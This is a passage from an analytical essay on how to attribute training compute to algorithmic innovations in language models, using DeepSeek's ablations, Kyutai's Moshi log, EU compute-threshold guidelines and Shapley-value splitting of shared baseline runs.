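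The baseline needs tuning too, since a new method can look good simply because the old one had poor settings. DeepSeek gave its two baselines the same penalty strengths as two earlier models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and DeepSeek-V2. Any runs used to choose those strengths took place in an earlier project. They do not belong in the compute used for load balancing, because DeepSeek needed the settings for the earlier models regardless of any later work. A newcomer would have had to search for those settings, and so would have required more compute than DeepSeek.

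López-Rauhut and colleagues argue that it is also harder to tell which work belongs to a whole project at an established laboratory, where projects draw on earlier ones. Kyutai was a new laboratory and built Moshi from scratch, so the log covers nearly all the research behind the model. They give this difference as one of three reasons why final training took less than 4% of the compute for Moshi but 31% for BLOOM, an open language model. The BLOOM figure covers only the work done on the cluster that trained the final model.

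### Ablations that come after the decision

The catalogue counts ablations as development, but the Moshi log gives a reason to doubt that they belong there. According to López-Rauhut and colleagues, the project's ablations and safety analyses came "mostly after the final model had already been trained". They took 11% of the project's compute, or about 41 of its 372 GPU years, which is roughly three times as much as training the final model. Kyutai ran 80 ablations, 13 of which took more than a GPU year each.

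A run that starts after the final model exists cannot have influenced its design. These ablations justified choices that Kyutai had already made, and one could attribute their compute to publishing the work. López-Rauhut and colleagues list writing the scientific paper among the ablations' purposes. They also suggest that most such comparisons would work with smaller models or far fewer training steps. If so, Kyutai could have produced this evidence with much less compute than it used.

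The case for counting these comparisons is that other developers adopt a method because of the evidence they provide. A released model's overall quality does not show which of its components helped, so a developer about to use millions of GPU hours on a final run has good reason to want a comparison that isolates the component in question. That comparison is equally useful to the developer whether it was run before or after someone else's final run.

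A test run for one model can also serve a later one. DeepSeek (2026) adopted multi-token prediction in DeepSeek-V4 "without modification" because it had already validated the method in DeepSeek-V3. The larger of the two V4 models has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, and the smaller has 13 billion and was trained on 32 trillion. By the usual formula, pre-training both took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The earlier ablation took 1.4% of that.

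This is weaker support for counting ablations than it first appears. DeepSeek was relying on its own earlier work and had seen the complete DeepSeek-V3 perform well with multi-token prediction. It might have kept the method even without an ablation. It may also have run new, unpublished checks. A case in which an outside company adopted a method solely because of a published ablation would be better evidence.

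Leaving out ablations would remove most of what the catalogue measures, because papers that introduce an innovation consist largely of comparisons. It would remove the whole row for DeepSeek's multi-token prediction test and nearly half the compute for the Transformer. The definition of compute required includes confirming the innovation, so an estimate that follows it has to count some ablations.

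A sensible compromise is to count ablations separately and mark those run after the design was final. Readers can then subtract the late ones to estimate what it took to build the model, or keep them to estimate what it took to establish the method. The DeepSeek-V3 report does not date its ablations, so nobody outside the company can make this subtraction for load balancing or multi-token prediction. Safety analyses should not count toward the innovation at all, because they examine the finished model rather than one component. The 11% for Moshi includes such analyses, so it is an upper limit for the ablations.

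### Validation at scale

The two large runs took 79% of the compute in DeepSeek's load-balancing test. There is good reason to count them as part of the innovation, because gains in small models often disappear in large ones.

The argument against counting the larger pair is that the size of the test depends on the developer's plans. If DeepSeek had been planning a model with 2 billion active parameters, the small pair would have been enough, and developing the same method would have taken 4.1 × 10²² FLOP instead of 1.86 × 10²³. As companies train larger models, the estimated compute for an innovation rises even if the idea is no harder to find.

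Barnett notes that only some of the catalogued papers include large-scale validation, and that the remaining validation may be scattered across later papers. Two entries can therefore differ because one team put its large test in the first paper and the other put it in the next. By their entries, the first paper on multi-token prediction used 140 times as much compute as the first paper on load balancing, but some of that gap comes from where the large tests were published.

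An analyst can avoid this problem by attaching a model size to every estimate. Load balancing then has three correct estimates: 2.76 × 10²¹ FLOP for the evidence in the originating paper, 4.1 × 10²² FLOP with a test at 2.4 billion active parameters, and 1.86 × 10²³ FLOP with a further test at 20.9 billion. A cap of 10²² FLOP on the whole project would have allowed the originating paper but not one run of the later test.

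The estimate should exclude the final runs of models that use the innovation, even though a final run is the largest test of any method. DeepSeek describes DeepSeek-V2 as having validated two architectures, and DeepSeek-V3 as the first validation of its 8-bit training method on an extremely large model. But DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 1,200 times as much compute as the experiments in the load-balancing paper, and DeepSeek would have trained a new model with or without the paper's method. Including the run in the estimate for load balancing would make everything else in it negligible, and including it in full for every innovation in the model would count it dozens of times.

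### Repeats by other developers

Fill-in-the-middle rearranges training text so that a model learns to complete a gap from the words on both sides, which is useful for editing code. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the 2022 paper that introduced it to large language models took 6.55 × 10²² FLOP. The catalogue has a separate row for DeepSeek's 2024 validation of the method, which took more compute, at 8.64 × 10²² FLOP.

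That second figure probably includes a final run. To three digits, it equals the compute for training a model with 2.4 billion active parameters on 6 trillion tokens. Those numbers match the smaller version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the programming model whose report the catalogue cites. If this reading is correct, the catalogue counts a released model's entire training run as validation of fill-in-the-middle but leaves out an experiment that DeepSeek designed specifically to test load balancing.

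A repeat can produce new knowledge, for example by showing that a method works with different data, on another architecture or at a larger size. But if every repeat counted, popular innovations would seem to have taken more compute to develop simply because many companies had adopted them. Ten more repeats like DeepSeek's would add 8.64 × 10²³ FLOP to the estimate for fill-in-the-middle, although the method would be no harder to invent.

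A repeat should therefore count towards the innovation only if it answered a question that earlier tests had left open. Otherwise, it belongs to the compute used to develop the model that adopts the method. DeepSeek's load-balancing test counts towards the innovation. Each run in the small pair used about seven times as much compute as all the experiments in the originating paper together, so that paper could not show how the method would perform at such a scale. The fill-in-the-middle repeat is harder to classify because DeepSeek used another kind of model, but training a model for release does not isolate the effect of one method.

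### Earlier work on which the idea rests

Load balancing is useful only in a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek applied it to its own design, DeepSeekMoE. Barnett estimates that the experiments for that design used 1.19 × 10²³ FLOP. Adding that compute would bring the total for load balancing to 3.05 × 10²³ FLOP, about 110 times the catalogue's figure. DeepSeekMoE also modifies older designs, which build on the Transformer. The catalogue excludes the compute used to develop earlier designs like these, and Barnett lists this as a limitation.

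An innovation's estimate could include the runs behind the earlier innovations it depends on, since it would have been impossible without them. But then the Transformer's experiments would be counted in nearly every later entry, and the catalogue's total would exceed the compute actually used. There would also be no natural place to stop, because the Transformer relied on earlier work on attention, which relied on still earlier work on translation.

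A compute cap limits what one developer can do in a given period, so judging a cap means checking whether each step in a line of ancestors would have fitted under it. The sum over all the ancestors is the wrong measure, because they come from many developers over many years. Of the Transformer, DeepSeekMoE and load balancing, DeepSeekMoE took by far the most compute in its first paper, so it is the step most likely to exceed a cap. A cap of 10²² FLOP per project would have ruled out that paper's experiments in their published form.

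Even so, the cap might not have prevented load balancing. DeepSeek cites GShard, an older mixture-of-experts design, as an example that relies on the penalty, and the bias could replace the penalty there too. Before an analyst treats an earlier innovation as necessary, it is worth checking whether the later one could have grown out of something that took less compute to develop.

Anyone can use a published idea without repeating its experiments, but a run that starts from trained parameters depends on someone having done that training. Kyutai started Moshi's main model from the parameters of Helium, a text model it had trained for the purpose. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute 14% of the project's compute to Helium and 60% to the main model. An estimate for the main model could reasonably be 74% of the project's compute for a developer who would have to train a text model first, or 60%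 for one who can download a suitable model.

Moshi's log also shows lineage within a single project. Kyutai's data generator, which produces synthetic conversations for training, is a variant of the main model. In post-training, the final run took 10.6% of all the compute for the data generator but only 0.9% for the main model. López-Rauhut and colleagues explain that the data generator was easier to develop because the main model came first. A breakdown by component therefore makes the earlier component seem to need more compute than the later one, partly because the team built it first.

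### What counts as one innovation

Some of the catalogue's 36 rows cover the same idea. Multi-token prediction and fill-in-the-middle have two rows each, and three rows concern 8-bit arithmetic, with estimates of 1.39 × 10²¹, 5.51 × 10²¹ and 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP. Merging each of these groups into one row would leave 32 innovations.

More of the catalogue's rows could be merged. Three are for pipeline parallelism, which spreads a model's layers over several chips. There are two each for scaling laws, memory-saving ways of computing attention, rotary position embeddings (a way of representing word order), and ZeRO (a family of memory-saving training methods). Merging these would leave 26 rows. But it would combine methods that developers use side by side, and one of the 8-bit papers, *LLM.int8()*, is about running trained models, not training them.

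The catalogue includes 8-bit research that led up to DeepSeek-V3 but not the 8-bit research that DeepSeek did for it. Barnett includes work that inspired a component of the model if the developers cite it, so the earlier papers on low-precision training that DeepSeek cites have rows. DeepSeek also developed its own 8-bit method for DeepSeek-V3 and devoted an appendix to ablations, including a comparison with 16-bit training, but that method has no row.

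An analyst can also divide innovations more finely than the catalogue does. In the load-balancing test, the treated models had no auxiliary loss. For the released DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek combined the bias with a very small penalty that prevents extreme imbalance within a single text. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek kept the bias and the small penalty but changed the function that calculates the experts' scores. A strict analyst could count these as three innovations, and the published ablation would then confirm only the first, which neither DeepSeek-V3 nor DeepSeek-V4 uses.

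A workable description names the change a developer would make to an existing model and leaves out details the developer would expect to adjust. Nearly the whole catalogue becomes one innovation if the description is as broad as "more efficient training", while almost no innovation has any evidence if it includes every setting. "Balance the experts with a bias instead of relying on a penalty" covers all three versions. "Train the model to predict more than one token ahead" covers both rows for multi-token prediction, so an analyst using that description should add the compute from both and count one innovation. An analyst interested in DeepSeek's particular module should use the second row alone and treat the first paper as an ancestor.

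### Rules written for whole models

Regulators and companies have already had to decide which runs count, but for whole models rather than single innovations. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches of a model because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Critics would count discarded branches, because leaving them out lets developers hide a large part of their work from regulators. They would exclude compute used to produce resources that were already openly available, which is close to leaving out research lineage.

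In April 2025 the EU AI Office, which supervises developers under the AI Act, published for comment a draft rule on which compute counts toward the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), excluded work done before the large pre-training run, including research and development, prototyping, smaller test runs and the tuning of settings. An estimate that followed this rule would leave out an innovation's first trials, tuning and early ablations.

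The final version, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), came out on 18 July 2025 and uses a different test. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. But the Commission lets them leave out compute that contributes "only through lessons learnt by humans". Its examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data. Developers may also leave out evaluations that do not improve the model.

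Some discarded work does count. If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic text and trains on the best 10, the European Commission requires it to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. A team that tries four versions of a layer and keeps one arguably needed all four too, but a researcher uses those results to choose the design, whereas the selected text goes directly into training. Developers increasingly use AI systems to run experiments and choose the next ones, and the words "by humans" leave some doubt about how the exemption applies to such experiments.

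An algorithmic innovation is almost by definition a lesson learnt by humans. The Commission's rule counts zero compute for load balancing, since neither the originating paper nor the later test passed any parameters or data to DeepSeek-V3. That makes sense for a threshold meant to identify capable models, because two identical models are equally capable however much research came before them. It also means that nobody can use compute declared under the Act to estimate how much compute an innovation took to develop.

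Excluding experiments can affect which models cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below it. If the experiments took two to four times as much compute as pre-training, as the Interconnects newsletter guessed, counting them would bring the total to between 9.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, probably over the threshold. Counting only the published tests of load balancing and multi-token prediction would bring it to about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

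### A decision procedure

An analyst can settle most cases in six steps.

1. Describe the innovation as a change to an existing model, and name the largest model size at which the estimate should cover evidence that it works.
2. For each run, work out what the developers wanted to learn. Keep the trials, tuning runs and ablations that tested this innovation, including versions that lost. Drop runs that tested other ideas, chose settings any model needs or checked the safety of the finished model.
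3. Put ablations on a separate line, and mark those that the developers ran after they had fixed the design.
4. Add later tests, whoever ran them, if they settled something that earlier tests had left open and do not exceed the size named at the start. Leave out final runs.
5. Leave out the research on which the innovation builds. If a run started from an existing trained model, report the compute for that model separately.
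6. Publish the subtotals as well as the total, so that readers with another purpose can add them up differently.

For models of up to 20.9 billion active parameters, this procedure gives 1.86 × 10²³ FLOP for load balancing, plus an unknown amount for the six runs without token counts. It gives 5.59 × 10²³ FLOP for multi-token prediction. The ratio between the two methods' estimates falls from 140 to 3.

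## Dividing baselines and other shared runs

The estimates of 1.86 × 10²³ FLOP for load balancing and 5.59 × 10²³ FLOP for multi-token prediction both count every baseline in full, which is correct if each baseline served only one innovation. When a team compares several ideas with the same baseline, it uses less compute than the sum of the separate estimates, and an analyst has to decide how much of the baseline's compute to assign to each idea.

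### Rules for a single baseline

Suppose one baseline run takes B FLOP and serves k innovations. Each innovation i also has its own treated run, which takes cᵢ FLOP. If the treated runs take C FLOP altogether, the team used B + C FLOP in total.

| Rule | Share of innovation i | Sum of all shares |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the baseline in full to each | cᵢ + B | C + kB |
| Charge it to none | cᵢ | C |
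| Split it equally | cᵢ + B/k | C + B |
| Split it in proportion to the treated runs | cᵢ + B × cᵢ/C | C + B |
| Charge it to whichever came first | cᵢ + B for the first, cᵢ for the rest | C + B |
| Shapley value | cᵢ + B/k | C + B |

Assigning the full baseline to each of k innovations counts it k times. With two innovations and runs of equal size, the shares add up to four runs when the team did three, and with many innovations the sum approaches twice the true total. Assigning the baseline to none of them leaves it out of the total. Under the other four rules, the shares add up to the true total. Of these, only the first-come rule depends on the order in which the team tested its ideas, which papers seldom report.

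The two rules whose figures don't sum to the total are still useful. A team that tested only innovation i would need cᵢ + B, so full charging gives the figure to compare with a compute cap. The other rule gives cᵢ, the compute saved by dropping innovation i and keeping the others. Adding figures across innovations, for instance to see how a company divided its research compute, requires one of the remaining rules.

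ISO 14044, the international standard for life cycle assessment, covers the same problem in factories that make several products. It requires the products' shares to add up to the factory's total. Analysts should avoid dividing the total where they can, either by breaking the process into parts that serve one product each or by assessing the products together. If they have to divide it, they should do so by physical cause and effect or, if that fails, by something like the products' prices. Innovations have no prices, but the rest of the advice applies. An analyst can publish one figure for a group of innovations tested together, or look for the part of a shared run that only one of them needed.

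Some shared compute can't be traced to particular parts of a project. López-Rauhut and colleagues match Moshi's training runs to parts of the system, but they keep failed runs in a category common to all the parts. Debugging and failed runs together took almost 14% of the project's compute, so using some rule to divide them among the parts could have noticeably changed each part's share.

### Averaging over every order

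The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1951. It starts from the first-come rule and removes the dependence on order by averaging. Innovations arrive one at a time, and each pays for the compute that its arrival adds. If v(S) is the compute needed to test a group S of innovations, the share of innovation i is the sum, over every group S that does not contain i, of

|S|! × (k − 1 − |S|)! / k! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

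where |S| is the number of innovations in the group. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

With a single baseline, v is zero for the empty group. For any other group, it is B plus the members' treated runs. The first innovation to arrive therefore adds B and its own treated run, and every later one adds only its treated run. Each innovation comes first in 1/k of the orders, so its average is

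(1/k) × (cᵢ + B) + (1 − 1/k) × cᵢ = cᵢ + B/k

This is the same as an equal split when the innovations need baselines of the same length, but not when the lengths differ. Suppose one innovation needs a baseline of 10 units and another needs 100, and the first 10 units of the long run can serve both. An equal split assigns 50 units to the first innovation, five times what its own baseline would have taken.

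Airports have the same difficulty, because a runway long enough for the largest aircraft also serves the small ones. *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (Littlechild and Owen, 1973) showed that a rule already proposed for landing charges, which divides the cost of each stretch of runway equally among the aircraft that need it, gives the Shapley value. In the example, both innovations need the first 10 units and only the second needs the other 90, so the rule assigns 5 units to the first and 95 to the second.

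Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, gives the general formula. If the baselines that the innovations need run from the shortest, b₁, to the longest, bₖ, innovation i bears

b₁/k + (b₂ − b₁)/(k − 1) + … + (bᵢ − bᵢ₋₁)/(k − i + 1)

and its own treated run comes on top. Thomson's survey also sets a minimum standard for any rule: no group of users should pay more than a facility of their own would cost. The landing-charge rule always meets it, while the equal split of 50 and 50 breaks it.

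*The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees* (Dubey, 1982) lists natural properties that a division of runway costs should have and finds that only the Shapley value has them all. *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value* (Dubey, 2018) extends the analysis to any collection of shared facilities. If each facility's cost depends only on the facility, splitting it equally among the users gives the Shapley value. The proof treats each facility as a separate problem and adds up the results, which the Shapley value allows. For each facility, non-users add no cost, so they pay nothing, and the users are interchangeable, so they pay the same. Dubey reports that high school students, fashion designers, actors and politicians all proposed this split when asked, without knowing any game theory.

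This result removes nearly all the arithmetic for someone working from a development log. They only have to list the innovations each run served and divide the run's compute by the number listed. Averaging directly over every possible order of ten innovations would mean going through 3.6 million orders.

The same method works when a treated run becomes the next baseline, as in Hugging Face's routine of adding each successful change before testing another. Suppose a team tests two changes this way, using three runs of equal size. The first run is needed only for the first change, the second for both, and the third only for the second change. Splitting the second run equally gives each change a share of one and a half runs. In a longer chain, the first and last changes still have shares of one and a half runs, and each change in between has a share of one.

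Dubey's model assumes that every user must use the facilities assigned to it, but real teams have more choice. A team that tests a minor idea against an existing large baseline might have trained a much smaller one if it had needed its own. The smaller run would then be the right basis for that idea's share of the baseline's compute, but teams rarely report what they would have done.

### A hypothetical shared baseline at DeepSeek

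This hypothetical example assumes that DeepSeek's large tests of multi-token prediction and load balancing shared a single baseline, trained on 578 billion tokens. The baseline and the treated run for load balancing take 7.25 × 10²² FLOP each, and the shorter treated run for multi-token prediction takes 6.77 × 10²² FLOP, for a total of 2.13 × 10²³ FLOP.

Multi-token prediction needs only the first 540 billion tokens of the baseline, which took 6.77 × 10²² FLOP. Load balancing needs those and the last 38 billion, which took another 0.48 × 10²² FLOP. The table shows the result of each rule in units of 10²² FLOP.

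| Rule | Multi-token prediction | Load balancing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full to each, for the part it needs | 13.54 | 14.50 | 28.04 |
| To none | 6.77 | 7.25 | 14.02 |
| Whole baseline split equally | 10.40 | 10.87 | 21.27 |
| In proportion to the treated runs | 10.27 | 11.00 | 21.27 |
| Multi-token prediction comes first | 13.54 | 7.72 | 21.27 |
| Load balancing comes first | 6.77 | 14.50 | 21.27 |
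| Shapley value | 10.16 | 11.11 | 21.27 |

Full charging overcounts the total by 6.77 × 10²² FLOP because it counts the part of the baseline that both tests need twice. The Shapley value averages the two rows that depend on order, which gives 1.02 × 10²³ FLOP for multi-token prediction and 1.11 × 10²³ FLOP for load balancing.

The equal, proportional and Shapley rules agree to within 3% here because the two tests are similar. Choosing among them matters far less than finding out whether the tests shared a baseline. If an analyst assigns the whole baseline to multi-token prediction when load balancing also used it, the estimate is a third too high.

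The rules give more divergent results when the treated runs differ in size. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021) compared roughly 40 changes to the Transformer with one baseline. One variant, the Universal Transformer, applies the same layer repeatedly and took about four times as many operations as the baseline. A proportional split would assign it about four times as much of the baseline's compute as an ordinary variant, although both used the baseline in the same way.

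The proportional rule does have the advantage of not depending on how finely the analyst divides innovations. Suppose a team tries four versions of a new layer and one version of another idea, all with runs of the same size. The proportional rule assigns four-fifths of the baseline to the layer whether the four versions count as one innovation or four. The Shapley value assigns the layer half if they count as one innovation and four-fifths if they count as four. An analyst who uses the Shapley value should therefore decide what counts as one innovation before looking at the results.

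The number of users, k, can also be too low because a paper leaves out ideas that failed. If a team tests two ideas against the same baseline but publishes only one, readers will assign the whole baseline to that idea. A share calculated from published users is therefore at least as high as the true share.

### When part of a run can serve as a baseline

The hypothetical example treats the model after 540 billion tokens of training as a finished baseline. Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Whether a checkpoint makes a fair baseline depends on how the learning rate changes during the run.

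Most developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the prediction error falls noticeably as they do. Comparing a baseline checkpoint from before the end with a shorter treated run that completed its own schedule therefore makes the innovation look better than it is, because the checkpoint has missed some of this improvement.

The size of this bias depends on the learning-rate schedule. Many teams lower the rate along a cosine curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. If the rate falls to a tenth of its peak over 578 billion tokens, it is already down to 11% of the peak at 540 billion, so the bias would be small. If the rate instead declines linearly, and only during the last 10% of training, the checkpoint would be just a third of the way through the decline and would make a poor baseline.

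In the second case, the team could go back to a checkpoint from before the learning rate began to fall and finish a 540-billion-token version separately. If the learning rate had been constant until then, this would take another 54 billion tokens, or 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the compute for a separate baseline. This extra compute would count toward multi-token prediction alone.

With some learning-rate schedules, a short run can be identical to the start of a longer one. Fedus and colleagues pre-trained with a learning rate that falls with the square root of the number of steps completed, so its value at any step does not depend on the length of the run. They trained each model for 524,288 steps and also report results from five runs of 65,536 steps. One of the five could have been the first eighth of the long run, in which case each model took the compute of 1.5 full-length runs. If all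 five were separate, the total was 1.625. Their description is consistent with both.

DeepSeek held the learning rate constant in the final run of DeepSeek-V3 from shortly after the start until the model had seen 10 trillion tokens. Any checkpoint from that stretch would be a fair baseline for a treated run at the same constant rate. DeepSeek also kept a running average of the model's parameters, which gives an early estimate of how well the model will perform after the learning rate falls. The DeepSeek-V3 report doesn't give the learning rate schedule for the ablations, so an outsider cannot tell whether a shared baseline would have been fair for them.

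### Finding reused runs in published tables

Papers often print the same run in several tables without noting the repetition. You can usually tell from matching scores, because separate runs of the same design differ slightly with their random seeds. If a score has a standard deviation of 0.24 points between runs, two runs will agree to two decimal places only about 1% of the time. When four or five scores all match, the rows almost certainly describe one run.

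*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports a baseline with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 6.026 and scores of 73.07 on HellaSwag, 58.79 on MMLU and 52.92 on GSM8K. The same four numbers appear in three tables. Those tables have 29 rows for models with 2.54 billion active parameters trained on 400 billion tokens, but only 20 of the rows are distinct. Each training run takes 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, so counting every row would give 1.77 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 1.22 × 10²³, an overestimate of 45%.

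Comparing whole rows is better than comparing single scores. One of the repeated models in that study has the same perplexity, HellaSwag score and MMLU score in two tables, but its GSM8K score is 53.97 in one and 51.33 in the other. The difference most likely comes from a typing error or a second evaluation, since a separate training run probably wouldn't reproduce the other three numbers.

In the DeepSeek-V3 report, by contrast, the small models in the two main ablations have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same 1.33 trillion tokens, so the two ablations could have shared a baseline.

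| Test | Multi-token baseline | Load balancing with penalty | Load balancing with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile (prediction error) | 0.729 | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| MMLU | 50.0 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| TriviaQA | 56.9 | 58.3 | 58.5 |
| HumanEval | 20.7 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| MBPP | 35.8 | 36.6 | 35.8 |
| GSM8K | 25.4 | 27.1 | 29.6 |

The multi-token baseline matches neither of the other two models. It shares one score with the model that uses the bias (35.8 on the programming test MBPP), but scores are printed to only one decimal place, so an occasional coincidence is unsurprising. The large models don't match either, and they trained on different numbers of tokens. DeepSeek therefore probably trained a separate baseline for each test at each size.

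A mismatch is weaker evidence than a match, because the same model can score differently when evaluated twice. DeepSeek mentions that changes to its evaluation software slightly shifted the results for DeepSeek-V2. That explanation is less likely here, because both tables list the same tests with the same number of worked examples in the prompt, and the scores differ on nearly all the tests.

If all the baselines were separate, the eight runs took 3.57 × 10²³ FLOP, and we can attribute each baseline in full to its own test without double-counting. Sharing the baselines would have saved 8.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 24%. This is one way the compute used can exceed the compute required.

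The report's 8-bit ablation may also include a reused run. It too has a small baseline with about 16 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, this time in 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek published training loss curves for this comparison but no test scores, so readers can't check whether the baseline matches one in the other tables. If it does appear there, adding up the three ablations overcounts by 1.9 × 10²² FLOP.

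### Papers that test many variants

The catalogue assigns all of a paper's compute to the innovation that a later model adopted, even if the paper tested several candidates. One example is SwiGLU, which Llama 3 uses in its feed-forward layers, where each token is processed separately. The original version of these layers multiplies the token's numbers by one matrix, applies a simple function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A gated version adds a third matrix, whose output scales the function's output number by number.

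*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared eight designs, three ungated and five gated. Each had one pre-training run of 524,288 steps and four of 65,536 steps, so together they took as much compute as 12 full-length runs. Fedus and colleagues give 223 million parameters for a model of the same dimensions. With 65,536 tokens per step, the usual formula gives 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the 12 runs. This is within 1% of the catalogue's 5.56 × 10²⁰ for SwiGLU, so Barnett apparently counted the pre-training of all eight designs.

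The catalogue's total is probably too high for a separate reason. As in the original Transformer, each token passes through either the encoder or most of the decoder, and counting the two separately gives about 3.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. But Shazeer also fine-tuned each design for 131,072 steps, which would add roughly a sixth. Neither correction changes how the compute divides among the designs.

If the three ungated designs are baselines for the five gated ones, the Shapley value assigns SwiGLU all the compute for its own design and a fifth of the compute for the three baselines. That comes to 1.11 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a fifth of the catalogue's figure. If the only baseline is the design that Shazeer labels as the baseline, the other seven designs share its compute, and SwiGLU's total falls to 7.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

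Assigning all of the paper's compute to SwiGLU is hard to defend on the results alone, because another gated design, GEGLU, did just as well. After the full-length runs, GEGLU's prediction error was 1.633 and SwiGLU's was 1.636. In the short runs, the gap between them was smaller than the variation between SwiGLU runs. If Meta had chosen GEGLU, the catalogue would have assigned the same 5.56 × 10²⁰ FLOP to GEGLU. A catalogue that covered users of both would have to count the paper's compute twice or divide it.

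But the whole figure is reasonable if the innovation is the gated feed-forward layer and SwiGLU is just the version Meta picked. Shazeer could not have known in advance which gate would work. He offers no theory of why any of them does, and attributes their success to "divine benevolence". Someone repeating the work without knowing which gates work would need to test several. In that case, the catalogue's row should say "gated feed-forward layers", and the paper's other gates should not get their own rows.

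Qiu and colleagues' study has the same structure at a much larger scale. They added gates to attention, testing different positions and forms. The best version multiplies the output of each attention head by values between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. The main tables contain these distinct runs:

| Models | Runs | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts, 400 billion tokens | 20 | 1.22 × 10²³ |
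| 1.7 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 8 | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 4 | 4.1 × 10²² |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens | 2 | 7.1 × 10²² |
| Total | 34 | 2.67 × 10²³ |

The total may be slightly too high, because one of the four runs of a trillion tokens diverged and the team may have stopped it early. But the total also leaves out the extra parameters in some variants, which would add less than 5% to the first row.

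Four of the 20 mixture-of-experts runs are baselines. One is the unmodified model, and the other three have extra attention heads or experts, to check that the gates' benefit doesn't come only from added parameters. The other 16 runs are variants. If each variant were a separate innovation, the compute for the winning one would include its own run and a sixteenth of the four baseline runs, or 7.6 × 10²¹ of the 1.22 × 10²³ FLOP used for all 20 runs.

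The winner's total falls far less than that, because nearly all the later runs tested only this version. With those runs included, its total is about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 2.67 × 10²³ for the whole study. Choosing between one variant and the whole family changes the estimate by a factor of at least five for SwiGLU, but by less than two here, because Qiu and colleagues ran further large tests on the winner alone, while Shazeer tested every design equally.

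In a comparison as broad as the one by Fedus and colleagues, the shared baseline adds little to each variant's total because its compute is divided among 40 variants. Tuning can add more. They tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer after it performed badly with the standard settings, and those runs count only toward that variant. Most of the other modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Whether to count the compute for unsuccessful candidates toward a successful innovation matters more when the candidates come from an automated search.

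### Final runs that are also tests

A final training run can also test several innovations at once. DeepSeek-V3's final run was DeepSeek's first very large test of 8-bit training and its first full-size use of the new load-balancing method and multi-token prediction.

DeepSeek had already compared 8-bit with 16-bit training on smaller models. It trained one pair of models with about 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens, and another pair with about 230 billion parameters on around 0.9 trillion. The loss in the 8-bit runs stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit baseline. If these models had the same numbers of active parameters as those in the other ablations, the four runs took about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than either of the other two tests. DeepSeek also tried a simpler way of scaling the 8-bit numbers, and the model diverged. That run took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which also counts toward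 the 8-bit method.

The argument for adding no compute for the final run is the same as for load balancing, that DeepSeek would have trained the model anyway. The test may even have saved GPU hours, since a 16-bit run of the same size would probably have taken longer.

Dividing DeepSeek-V3's final run equally among the 17 innovations Barnett lists for it gives an absurd result. Each innovation would gain 1.9 × 10²³ of the run's 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than the catalogue's present estimate for all but one of them. The split fails because it treats every innovation as if it needed the entire run, when nobody would have done a run of that size just to test a number format.

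The runway rule gives a more sensible answer if the analyst can say how long a dedicated test would have been. Suppose DeepSeek would otherwise have trained the full-size model in 8-bit numbers on 540 billion tokens, the length of its large multi-token prediction test. That would have taken 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Both the 8-bit method and the release of the model required this first stretch of the final run, so the rule splits it equally between them and assigns the rest of the run to the release. The method's share is 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 2% of the run. This figure is proportional to the assumed length of the test, and only DeepSeek could know how long the test would really have been.

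One objection to counting none of the final run's compute is that the test put the run at risk. Some instabilities in 8-bit training appear only in runs much longer than 100 billion tokens, so the earlier ablations could not rule out a failure. DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. But suppose that, beforehand, there was a 10% chance of having to repeat a trillion tokens of training. The repeat would have taken 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the expected extra compute was 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. This belongs in a plan for developing such a method, but not in the compute used, because the failure never happened. If a record includes only successful tests, testing in final runs will appear to add no compute.

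A compute cap raises a different objection. The test added almost no compute at DeepSeek only because the company had enough for the final run. A developer limited to 10²³ FLOP could not have learned in the same way that 8-bit training works at this size. For that developer, the relevant figure is the size of the smallest run that would have shown whether it works, which could be anywhere from a few hundred billion tokens to the full 14.8 trillion.

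## Innovations that need almost no training compute

DeepSeek had to test 8-bit training by training models, because shorter numbers change the result of every calculation. Other methods change only how the chips carry out the calculations. If such a method is correct, it produces the same model as the old method, apart from rounding, so developers don't need a full training run to check the model's quality. They still have to measure speed and memory use, but both are nearly the same at every training step, so a few steps are enough.

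### How ZeRO saves memory

The simplest way to train one model on many chips is data parallelism, in which each chip keeps a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The chips then average their gradients (the numbers that show how to change each parameter) and all make the same update. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) set out to remove this duplication in *ZeRO*.

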